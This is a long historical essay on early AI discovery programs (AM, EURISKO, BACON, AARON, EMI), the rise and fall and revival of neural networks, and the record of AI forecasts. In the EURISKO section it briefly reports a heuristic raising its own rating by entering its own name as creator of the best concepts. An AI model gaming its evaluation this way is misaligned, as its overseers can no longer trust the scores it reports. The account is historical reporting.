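Douglas Lenat, who later started Cyc, wrote AM (for "Automated Mathematician") as his doctoral project at Stanford and finished it in 1976. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that an earlier program had left Lenat depressed because it could write a copy of a well-known learning program but nothing else. He had given it only the facts needed for that task. So he gave AM no target. He wrote down what a beginner in mathematics might know, started the program and watched what it did.

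Lenat gave AM 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and 243 heuristics. One heuristic was to make a more general version of any concept that had few examples. Others were to study the inverse of an interesting operation or to look at extreme cases. AM kept a list of possible tasks, used the heuristics to rate them, and worked on the highest-rated one.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explains how AM got from sets to numbers. Lenat had supplied a test for whether two lists are equal, which compares their first items and then does the same with the rest. AM generalised the test by ignoring what the items were, which left a test of whether two lists have the same length. It then used another rule to find a standard form in which any two lists of the same length would be equal. This rule replaced every item with the symbol T, so any list of three items became T, T, T. Lenat recognised these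 lists as the whole numbers and named the concept "Numbers".

AM then derived addition from joining lists, and multiplication from addition. It inverted multiplication to get divisors, and found the primes by looking at the extreme case of numbers with only two divisors. When it restricted addition to primes, it arrived at the conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had proposed in 1742. Mathematicians already knew all this, so AM was creative at most in Boden's psychological sense.

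After AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of its concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. For example, it defined numbers that were both odd and even.

### Why AM worked and why it stopped

Lenat first blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which did not suit numbers. He added some new ones by hand, but the share of good concepts rose only slightly.

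In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown looked instead at how AM represented its concepts. AM stored each concept as a short program in LISP, a language with close ties to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one mathematical concept often produced another. For example, removing the comparison of items from a test of whether two lists are equal leaves a test of whether they have the same length. On this account, much of AM's success came from Lenat's choice of programming language, although he didn't realize it when he made that choice.

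Haase found a more specific fault in the rule that produced numbers. It worked only once, because a list of identical Ts had no structure left for the rule to use. Haase argued that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use the concepts it produces to form new ones.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) doubted that anyone could learn much from AM as Lenat had described it. They used it as their example of an impressive program whose techniques were obscure, which made it a poor base for further research. Lenat agreed with their general point and many details. The 243 heuristics he had published were only about 150 separate pieces of code, some of them very large.

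By 1987, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum were offering yet another explanation, that AM had lacked the everyday knowledge people share. This was also the reasoning behind Cyc. In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), Thomas Dietterich complained that nobody had tested any of Lenat's explanations. He suspected that interesting concepts lay close together around AM's starting point, so that almost any search would have found them. Some evidence supported this. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by applying a set of operations by brute force.

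### EURISKO

AM had run out of discoveries, and Lenat tried to overcome this with a program that could also discover heuristics. In EURISKO, which he began in 1976, a heuristic was a concept like any other, and other heuristics could modify it. At first this failed, because small changes to the LISP code of a useful heuristic nearly always produced a useless one. AM's language had happened to suit its subject, but for EURISKO Lenat had to design a language that did. *EURISKO* describes this new language, which divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts.

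EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The game's rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat typed in 146 concepts, such as armour and agility, and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, much like the fleets most human players designed. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated a battle, drew up rules to explain why the winner had won, and used them to guide the next change. After about 10,000 battles it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

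That fleet won the American championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour. It was especially good at finding loopholes. One kind of hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left enough crew to run the ship.

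The winning fleet was new and valuable, so it meets the standard definition of a creative product. But Lenat had read the results every morning, deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and EURISKO 40 percent, adding that the program had come up with all the innovative designs. The game also suited the program unusually well, because people had hardly explored it and a simulation could determine which of two fleets was better.

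EURISKO did much less in mathematics, where it had no such referee. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, but no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat had also hoped it would improve its own control code, but its attempts always caused bugs. In one run, a new heuristic did nothing useful, but its rating kept rising because it entered its own name as the creator of the most highly rated concepts.

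### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow developed a series of programs called BACON from the late 1970s to find scientific laws in tables of measurements. The basic rules were simple:

- If a quantity stays constant, propose a law.
- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, consider their product.

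Johannes Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit it, P. In the table below, D is in multiples of the Earth's distance and P is in years.

| | Earth | Mars | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1.524 | 5.203 |
| P | 1 | 1.881 | 11.862 |
| D/P | 1 | 0.810 | 0.439 |
| D²/P | 1 | 1.235 | 2.282 |
| D³/P² | 1 | 1.000 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so the program takes the ratio D/P. This falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those as well:

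D/P × D²/P = D³/P²

The value of D³/P² stays within the margin that the programmers allow for measurement error, so BACON proposes that it is constant, which is Kepler's law. The first version found the law from data on three invented planets that obeyed it exactly. A later version, BACON.3, found it from more realistic figures.

In *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), the philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientists Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued that programs like BACON leave out the hard part. The programs start from representations that people have coded by hand, and so skip the process by which people make sense of a confusing situation. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, and little is left to discover once someone has decided that D and P are the numbers to compare. In a passage that Harkness picks out in *Salient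 Sentence Summary*, they accused BACON's developers of inadvertent "20-20 hindsight" for presenting the program with such neat columns.

Simon already had a partial answer from an experiment in which he and Yulin Qin gave 14 people the same kind of figures without revealing that they were about planets. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports that four of the 14 found Kepler's law, a fifth came very close, and their methods resembled BACON's. The experiment supports the claim that people find formulas roughly as BACON does, but these people had also received the right two columns. The version in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* meets the objection slightly better because it could identify and ignore irrelevant variables, but it still chose among variables that people had supplied. BACON's developers could also say that they had modelled only a small part of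 science, since they guessed that finding laws in data takes up 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time.

In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, the historian of science Albrecht Heeffer points out that Kepler had the necessary data for seventeen years before he found the law in 1618. Kepler was looking for musical and geometrical harmonies in the solar system and testing them against the observations, which is nearly the reverse of BACON's procedure. The program's rediscovery of the law of refraction looks even worse, because that law concerns the sines of the angles at which light enters and leaves a material, and the programmers had told BACON to examine the sines.

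Heeffer also shows that a quadratic formula fits the three invented planets exactly, and suspects that BACON's authors set up its rules to find Kepler's law instead. This is a weaker point, because a quadratic with three adjustable numbers can fit any three planets, whereas Kepler's law has only one and holds for all of them. BACON's rules did lead it to the better formula, although its authors also chose those rules.

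### AARON and EMI

Harold Cohen, a painter who had represented Britain at the Venice Biennale, began writing the program AARON in the early 1970s and worked on it until he died in 2016. His first rules covered how to draw lines, close shapes and keep figures from running into each other. In the 1980s he added facts about plants and human bodies, including how the joints bend, and AARON began to draw people among foliage. Cohen coloured many of these drawings by hand. In the 1990s he wrote rules for colour too, and built a machine to apply the paint.

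Unlike AM, AARON never ran out of new work to produce. It could make a different picture every night, and major museums showed its work. But it could not use a finished picture to change how it made the next one. Its style changed only when Cohen changed the program. He said he would not call AARON creative until it did things that were not a direct result of what he had put into it.

The American composer David Cope began Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, in 1981, when he was struggling to write an opera. He first tried programming rules of harmony, but the results were lifeless. He then entered scores by one composer and had the program cut them into short fragments. EMI searched for patterns that recurred in several works, which Cope called signatures, and labelled fragments by their role in a phrase, such as preparing for a cadence. It then built a new piece, mostly by following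 each fragment with another that began on the notes that had come next in the original work. Cope chose which works to enter and which of the resulting pieces to publish.

In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard a keyboard piece by Bach and two imitations, one by EMI and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The listeners thought EMI's piece was the real Bach and Larson's was the computer's. When Hofstadter played audiences a mazurka that EMI had composed in the style of Chopin, many trained musicians thought it was genuine.

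These results disturbed Hofstadter. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he had written that a program could not compose such music until it had lived in the world on its own and felt joy and sorrow. EMI had no such experience, and Hofstadter wondered whether Chopin, music, or the human mind was shallower than he had believed. His only comfort was that EMI had no style of its own and had to imitate an earlier composer's.

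The tests are good evidence that a program with no experience of life can write short pieces that pass for a master's, which counts against the forecast that such music requires a life like Chopin's. Writing these pieces is exploratory creativity at most, and Bach and Cope deserve some of the credit for it. Because the listeners were trying to recognise a style they already knew, the tests could not show whether a program could create a new one.

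### Whether the same limits apply to learned representations

All five programs produced striking results early on and then depended on their authors for further progress. It is less clear that they all reached a limit. Lenat stopped entering EURISKO in the tournament because the organisers threatened to end the event if it won again, and he moved on to Cyc.

In a Dutch article on the promises and disappointments of AI in science, *Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen*, Heeffer argues that BACON's limits should moderate what we expect of neural networks that look for laws in data. Those who train a neural network still choose the data and the measure of success. Ross King, who built the first robot to make scientific discoveries through its own experiments, makes this point about programs that predict in *The Past and Future of AI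 Scientists* (2026). He also describes the problem that AM and EURISKO addressed as still unresolved: how a machine can change the language in which it represents things and invent concepts its designers did not specify. EMI learned from data too, in a limited way, and never composed outside the styles of the composers it had learned from.

The counterargument is that learning from data removes the obstacles people blamed for the old failures. If AM stopped because its representation suited only some subjects, as Lenat and Brown thought, a neural network has an advantage, because training adjusts its representation to the subject. If AM stopped for lack of everyday knowledge, language models have absorbed much of that knowledge from text. Haase's requirement is also easier to meet. A language model can take its own output as input, and later versions of AlphaGo trained on games against themselves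 and improved far beyond the level of the human games the first version started from.

Dietterich's explanation is less encouraging. If AM succeeded because it started in a region full of interesting concepts, a learning program might also do well near what people have already written and then slow down. The region where it does well would be far larger than Lenat's 115 concepts, but no one could tell from its size alone where it ends. The open problems that AI systems settled in 2026 show that the region extends beyond what mathematicians had already proved.

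The precedent is therefore fairly strong evidence against programs that rely on hand-coded concepts, and much weaker evidence against deep learning. It is more worrying about whether a program can judge what it creates. AM had no clear test of success, such as winning a game of Go, so it had only Lenat's heuristics to separate good concepts from bad ones. A program that tried to create a new kind of music would be in much the same position.

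## Neural networks, twice written off before they succeeded

Neural networks are as old as symbolic AI. Most of the field gave up on them in the late 1960s and again in the 1990s, before they became the basis of deep learning. A list of AI's failed paradigms written in 1970 or 2000 could reasonably have included neural networks, which are now the dominant approach.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, designed the best-known early neural network, the perceptron. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first machine, the room-sized Mark I. Fixed, mostly random wires joined its "retina" of 400 light sensors to 512 association units. Adjustable connections led from the association units to eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Electric motors set the strengths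 of these adjustable connections.

A response unit switches on if the weighted sum of its incoming signals is above a threshold. For a unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, which are each 0 or 1, this means it is on when

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b > 0

where w1 and w2 are the connection strengths and b is the threshold with its sign reversed.

To train the unit, someone shows it examples and corrects its mistakes. If it is off when it should be on, b goes up by a fixed amount, and so does the strength of every connection whose input is 1. If it is on when it should be off, the same numbers go down. Nothing changes after a right answer. Suppose the unit has to learn "or", which means being on when at least one input is 1. All three numbers start at zero, each correction is 1, and the trainer goes through the inputs in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) again and again. The unit makes four mistakes and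 then no more:

| Input at the mistake | Unit's answer | Right answer | New w1 | New w2 | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | off | on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | on | off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | off | on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | on | off | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rosenblatt proved that if any set of connection strengths can do the task, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

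### The claims of 1958

The US Office of Naval Research paid for the perceptron and presented it to the press in July 1958. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, however, an IBM computer simulating a perceptron only had to identify whether each of 100 squares was on the left or the right, and it got 97 correct. This was easy for a perceptron, which treated two figures as similar if they covered much the same part of the retina. It could not recognise a square that had moved to a new place as the same shape.

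The reporters, whom Rosenblatt later compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", had not invented the excitement. The Navy's Digital Computer Newsletter (1958) announced that he had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept of a machine that could recognise its surroundings without human training. In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) also promised a machine that needed no training, but he conceded later in the article that the perceptron he had developed by then could not form meaningful classes by itself. Without an experimenter to guide it, it eventually gave the same response to everything. The next year he wrote of a machine "capable of having original ideas".

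An article in The Conversation uses the 1958 story to warn that people now make similar claims for AI and have forgotten the earlier failures. The warning is fair about timing, but neural networks can now recognise people, call out their names, and translate speech from one language to another, as Rosenblatt predicted later perceptrons would.

### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

"Exclusive-or" means that exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit with adjustable connections cannot learn it, however long the training lasts, because no suitable strengths exist. The four possible inputs would require:

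| Input | Right answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | off | b ≤ 0 |
| (1,0) | on | w1 + b > 0 |
| (0,1) | on | w2 + b > 0 |
| (1,1) | off | w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle requirements gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Adding the first and last gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0, so the four requirements cannot all be met.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output has a strength of −2. The output unit adds the two inputs to this signal and switches on if the total is above 0.5. For (1,1) it gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off, and for (1,0) or (0,1) it gets 1 and switches on. Researchers in the early 1960s knew that hidden units could do this, but they did not have a good procedure for learning the connection strengths.

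### What Minsky and Papert proved and what they guessed

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They studied machines in which each association unit receives input from only part of the retina and only the connections to the output can change. They proved that such a machine cannot determine whether the number of active points is odd or even, because at least one association unit would need input from the whole retina. With two points, this problem is exclusive-or.

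They also proved that these machines cannot efficiently determine whether a figure is in one piece. In one version of the proof, each association unit takes input from only a small circle. Suppose a long figure is in two pieces, and a certain change at either end joins them, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. No unit covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the total add up. To classify the joined figures correctly, each change alone must raise the total above the threshold. Both changes together raise it even further, so the machine wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as one piece. The contradiction is the same as before, with the ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

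Minsky and Papert had no such proof for networks with several layers of adjustable connections. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that they had treated a first step as the final design. He also pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. That was a good answer if the aim was to imitate human perception, but it did not help anyone train a network with more layers.

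### Did the book end the funding?

Olazaran interviewed many of those involved and found that research on neural networks had begun to decline before *Perceptrons*, which is popularly blamed for ending it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University could not train networks with several layers, and by the mid-1960s it was applying its methods to antennas and telephone lines. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and turned to a robot that used symbolic AI.

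Rosenblatt continued his work until he died in a boating accident in 1971, but he had trouble getting large grants well before the book came out. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that his office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could offer millions. Rosenblatt did not promise the kind of practical results that attracted such sums. Denicoff's former colleague Marshall Yovits doubted that more money would have helped, because the technology to build what Rosenblatt wanted did not exist.

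The book still mattered. Minsky had been making similar criticisms at conferences since the late 1950s, so they could influence researchers and funders before 1969. Papert later admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind the project, and that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were wasting research money. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran calls the book the last push and argues that people came to read it as a proof against all neural networks because symbolic AI was becoming established and needed justification. He assumes that technical superiority does not settle any scientific controversy, which may lead him to underrate the technical problem, but that assumption does not affect the evidence of when the two Stanford groups left.

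Papert (1988) thought that the usual story of why neural networks were written off, in which he was a leading character, resembled a fairytale. The simplest explanation is that single-layer networks had limits that nobody could remove, and nobody had a reliable way to train anything better.

### Backpropagation and the revival of 1986

Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the correct output. This is impossible for a hidden unit, because nobody knows in advance what its output should be. Backpropagation instead calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the error in the network's final output. This requires units that respond smoothly, because a small change usually has no effect on a unit that jumps from off to on.

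In the smallest example, an input x passes through a connection of strength u to a hidden unit, and the hidden unit's signal passes through a connection of strength v to the output unit. The output is y, the right answer is t, and the error is half the square of y − t. Increasing u slightly changes the error at the rate

(y − t) × s2 × v × s1 × x

Here s1 and s2 measure how steeply the hidden unit and the output unit respond to a change in their input. Training lowers u a little if the result is positive and raises it a little if the result is negative. In a larger network, the calculation starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, reusing each layer's results for the layer before it.

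David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986. Their networks learned exclusive-or and many other small tasks, and thousands of researchers took up the subject. Minsky and Papert had wondered whether somebody would find a powerful theorem about learning in such networks. Backpropagation had no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, because it can get stuck at connection strengths that no small change improves, but it often worked.

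The method resembled calculations that engineers had already used in control theory, and Paul Werbos had tried without success in the 1970s to interest people in using them for neural networks. Papert remarked that the 1986 demonstrations ran on small computers and could have been done "in 1970 with ease". Olazaran thinks this makes the method sound more obvious than it was, given that capable people had looked for such a method in the early 1960s and failed. If Papert was right about the computers, though, the delay up to 1986 was due to the lack of a training method and of enough people willing to try it, rather than to slow hardware.

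### The second loss of favour

Papert also warned that success on toy-sized problems might not carry over to realistic ones, and for many problems it did not for another two decades. One obstacle was that each extra layer multiplies the correction in the formula above by another slope, and the slope of the curve that most researchers used was never more than 1/4. Over ten layers, the slopes alone shrink the correction to less than a millionth of its original size, so the early layers hardly learn unless large connection strengths make up for it.

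Computers were also poorly suited to neural networks. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, explains that ordinary processors handled instructions one after another and lost time fetching numbers from memory, whereas training a network requires vast numbers of multiplications that could run at the same time. Collections of labelled examples were also small, and on these, rival methods such as support vector machines often did as well or better. Training these rivals also always led to the best solution the method allowed. In 2000, the organisers of NIPS, a leading conference that had grown up around neural networks, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

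Neural networks were still being used to read bank cheques when they were written off for the second time. This time the judgment was mostly that they had no great future, and unlike the limit on single units, it was not based on a proof.

### The ImageNet result of 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual competition, programs trained on about 1.2 million of them and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program made an error when its five best guesses did not include the right category. The winner in 2011 had an error rate of 25.8 percent. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network system, later called AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which used other methods.

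AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of connections at every position in an image. A feature that it learns in one corner is therefore recognisable in another, which the perceptron could not manage. Kunihiko Fukushima had built networks on this principle around 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained one with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. The two trained networks differ mainly in size:

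| | Postcode network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | about 1.2 million |
| Numbers describing each image | 256 | about 150,000 |
| Adjustable strengths | 9,760 | about 60 million |
| Training | three days on a workstation | five to six days on two graphics cards |

Some training methods had improved as well. AlexNet's units had a slope of exactly 1 whenever they were on, so their slopes did not shrink the corrections. During training, the program also switched off random units, which made it harder for the network to memorise its examples. These changes were important, but the network still used weighted sums much like Rosenblatt's and much the same learning procedure as Rumelhart and his co-authors had described.

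Demand from video games had made graphics cards cheap and powerful, and the cards happened to be good at the multiplications that neural networks need. Hooker notes that Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

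Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, sees this history as part of a general pattern. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge, and their ideas about how they think, into programs. This helps at first but later holds progress back, until a general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes it. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, for instance, programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation.

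The pattern is easier to see in hindsight. Sutton names search and learning as the methods that keep improving with more compute, but learning also includes Rosenblatt's rule, and no amount of compute would let a single unit learn exclusive-or. Researchers had to find a way to train more layers. AlexNet also relied on human knowledge, since its designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton concedes that modern vision programs still include convolution. His examples support a preference for general methods, but they would not have helped a researcher in 1995 predict which general method would work.

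Hooker puts more weight on luck. She says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it suits the available machines and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks struggled for decades and then succeeded because of hardware designed for games. She worries that chips specialised for today's networks will now hold back other ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about generative AI. Hardware built for transformers, the design behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect alternatives that might prove better.

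Hooker acknowledges that this explanation is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different machines. Hardware is also not entirely a matter of luck. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence its design, for example by writing programs that create a market for new kinds of chip. If Papert was right about the small computers of 1970, the lottery explains the wait between 1986 and 2012 much better than the earlier one.

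The two explanations affect a forecast differently. If Sutton is right, deep learning won largely because of a strength it still has, and it should keep improving as compute grows. If Hooker is right, its success is weaker evidence of its merits, and some of the paradigms listed as failures may be better than they look.

### When a verdict of failure expires

The 1969 proof about exclusive-or is still valid, but the judgement that networks with more layers were a dead end held only for the training methods, data and computers of the time. Someone who bet against neural networks in 2000 because they had failed twice would have lost. Judging whether a paradigm has failed therefore requires asking whether it reached a limit in principle or only lacked methods, data or computers that could become available later.

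Neural networks are famous because they came back, so their history cannot show how often abandoned approaches recover. Symbolic AI is a useful comparison because for years it was luckier in the tools available, which included programming languages suited to logic, LISP computers, and Japan's Fifth Generation machines. Ordinary computers have since become thousands of times faster. That speed helped heuristic search produce a chess champion, but it did not give Cyc the common sense that its staff were writing down by hand.

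## The record of predictions about AI

Histories of AI tend to repeat the most embarrassing forecasts, so they are a poor guide to how well people usually predict. Over the past fifteen years or so, researchers have collected many predictions and, where they could, compared them with what happened. Some leading researchers of the 1950s and 1960s were far too optimistic. Since 2016, forecasters have often underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and language, while some have overestimated progress with cars and robots.

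### What the early researchers predicted

Muehlhauser traced many famous predictions to their original sources and concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some forecasts were extreme. In 1962, for example, the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the most difficult problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years.

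One of the best-known predictions of the period may not be genuine. In *Life* magazine in November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Another researcher who had spent time with Darrach complained of imaginary quotations. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as nearly ready to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky was an optimist, though. In 1961 he thought that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", which had not happened when he died in 2016.

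Other researchers were more careful. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He also thought most predictions about technology were too cautious, because people extend trends in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, and because they predict improvements to existing inventions, such as faster trains, but overlook new ones, such as aeroplanes. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, debated McCarthy and Minsky in 1961 and told McCarthy he was "not at all converted".

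Muehlhauser was also impressed by Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report criticising AI, and judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant that it was impossible with those methods. Taken literally, those claims held for the next twenty years but proved wrong within sixty.

The earliest known survey of experts dates from 1972. Donald Michie reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. They had to say when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

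| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

No such machine existed when the first period ended in 1992 or when the second ended in 2022, so nearly six in ten respondents were too optimistic. But the largest group gave the only answer that has not been proved wrong. Minsky and Simon were prominent, but their views did not represent the whole field.

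By the time of the expert systems boom, few experts still expected human-level AI soon. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser studied contains only three published predictions of it between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers tried to restrain the boom, and coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where they warned one another about inflated expectations. So the common story that experts have repeatedly promised human-level AI, and been wrong each time, rests mainly on one period and a handful of people.

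### A misread spreadsheet

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, and reported that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This would suggest that AI researchers have no special insight into the future of their field.

The result came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person made their prediction. Its label "expert authority" seems to have covered experts who gave no further reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who used a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

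Armstrong then divided the predictions by who made them. In the table, "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

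AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, perhaps because people who expect it soon are more likely to work on it. Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour that range in every group except "others". Such a date is close enough to be interesting but too distant for anyone to check soon. The numbers are small, and they show only what people expected, since most of the dates had not arrived when he counted.

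The collection was also a poor sample. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a version of it and found that 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists who had met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and people questioned by one interviewer in 2011 and 2012. Searching machine learning researchers' publications might have produced quite different dates.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

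Later surveys put the same questions to everyone in a defined group. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The survey took place in May and June 2016. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and looked for the year in which the average reached 50 percent. The 32 milestones included several about creative work or hard mathematics:

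| Milestone | Respondents | Years until 50% chance | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | 41 | 10.8 | 2027 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 38 | 11.4 | 2027 |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 27 | 33 | 2049 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 45 | 33.8 | 2050 |
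| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 31 | 43.4 | 2059 |

The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too slow. In 2025 DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best student had scored 90.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year. One new task was to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". Respondents gave this a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2050, 27 years after the survey, a later date than for any of the other 38 tasks. AI systems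 settled famous open problems in 2026, and in November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. The forecast was far too slow, even if one can debate how much people contributed to a given proof.

The theorem milestone requires a machine to choose the theorems as well as prove them. Solving problems that mathematicians have already posed, even very hard ones, does not meet it. In 2023 researchers expected a machine to reach the milestone in 22 years.

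Expectations about the bestselling novel changed the most. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*, researchers surveyed in 2022 expected it in about 2038, and those surveyed in 2023 expected it in about 2030. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, also gives about 2030. The expected date moved nineteen years earlier between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the reverse of what happened to Good's prediction in the 1960s. This change in opinion doesn't show that the 2016 answer was wrong. The prediction is also hard to test as worded, because a book that is "good enough" for the bestseller list need not appear on it, and the list reflects sales, which depend on publicity as well as writing.

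In the 2016 survey, the same researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047.

Forecasts that were too slow can be given too much weight, because a forecast for 2050 can already have been proved too slow but can't yet be proved too fast. A fairer test uses the milestones whose dates have arrived. In 2016, researchers expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. They were too cautious about some of these, such as a program that could write a good high-school history essay, which they expected in about 2026 and ChatGPT could do by 2023. They were too confident about laundry, which is described below.

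### The Mathematical Olympiad and other tournament questions

Forecasting tournaments are a cleaner test because participants give probabilities for specific outcomes by specific dates. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and others superforecasters, who had very good records at predicting world events. The organisers had answers to 38 of its 172 questions when they published the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the answers concerned what AI systems could do:

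| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| The score that AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

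The forecasters underestimated progress in all four cases, and the people with the best general records underestimated it most. Better language models produced all of the results, so the four mistakes were not independent. Still, superforecasters gave odds of about 1 in 43 to an event that happened within three years.

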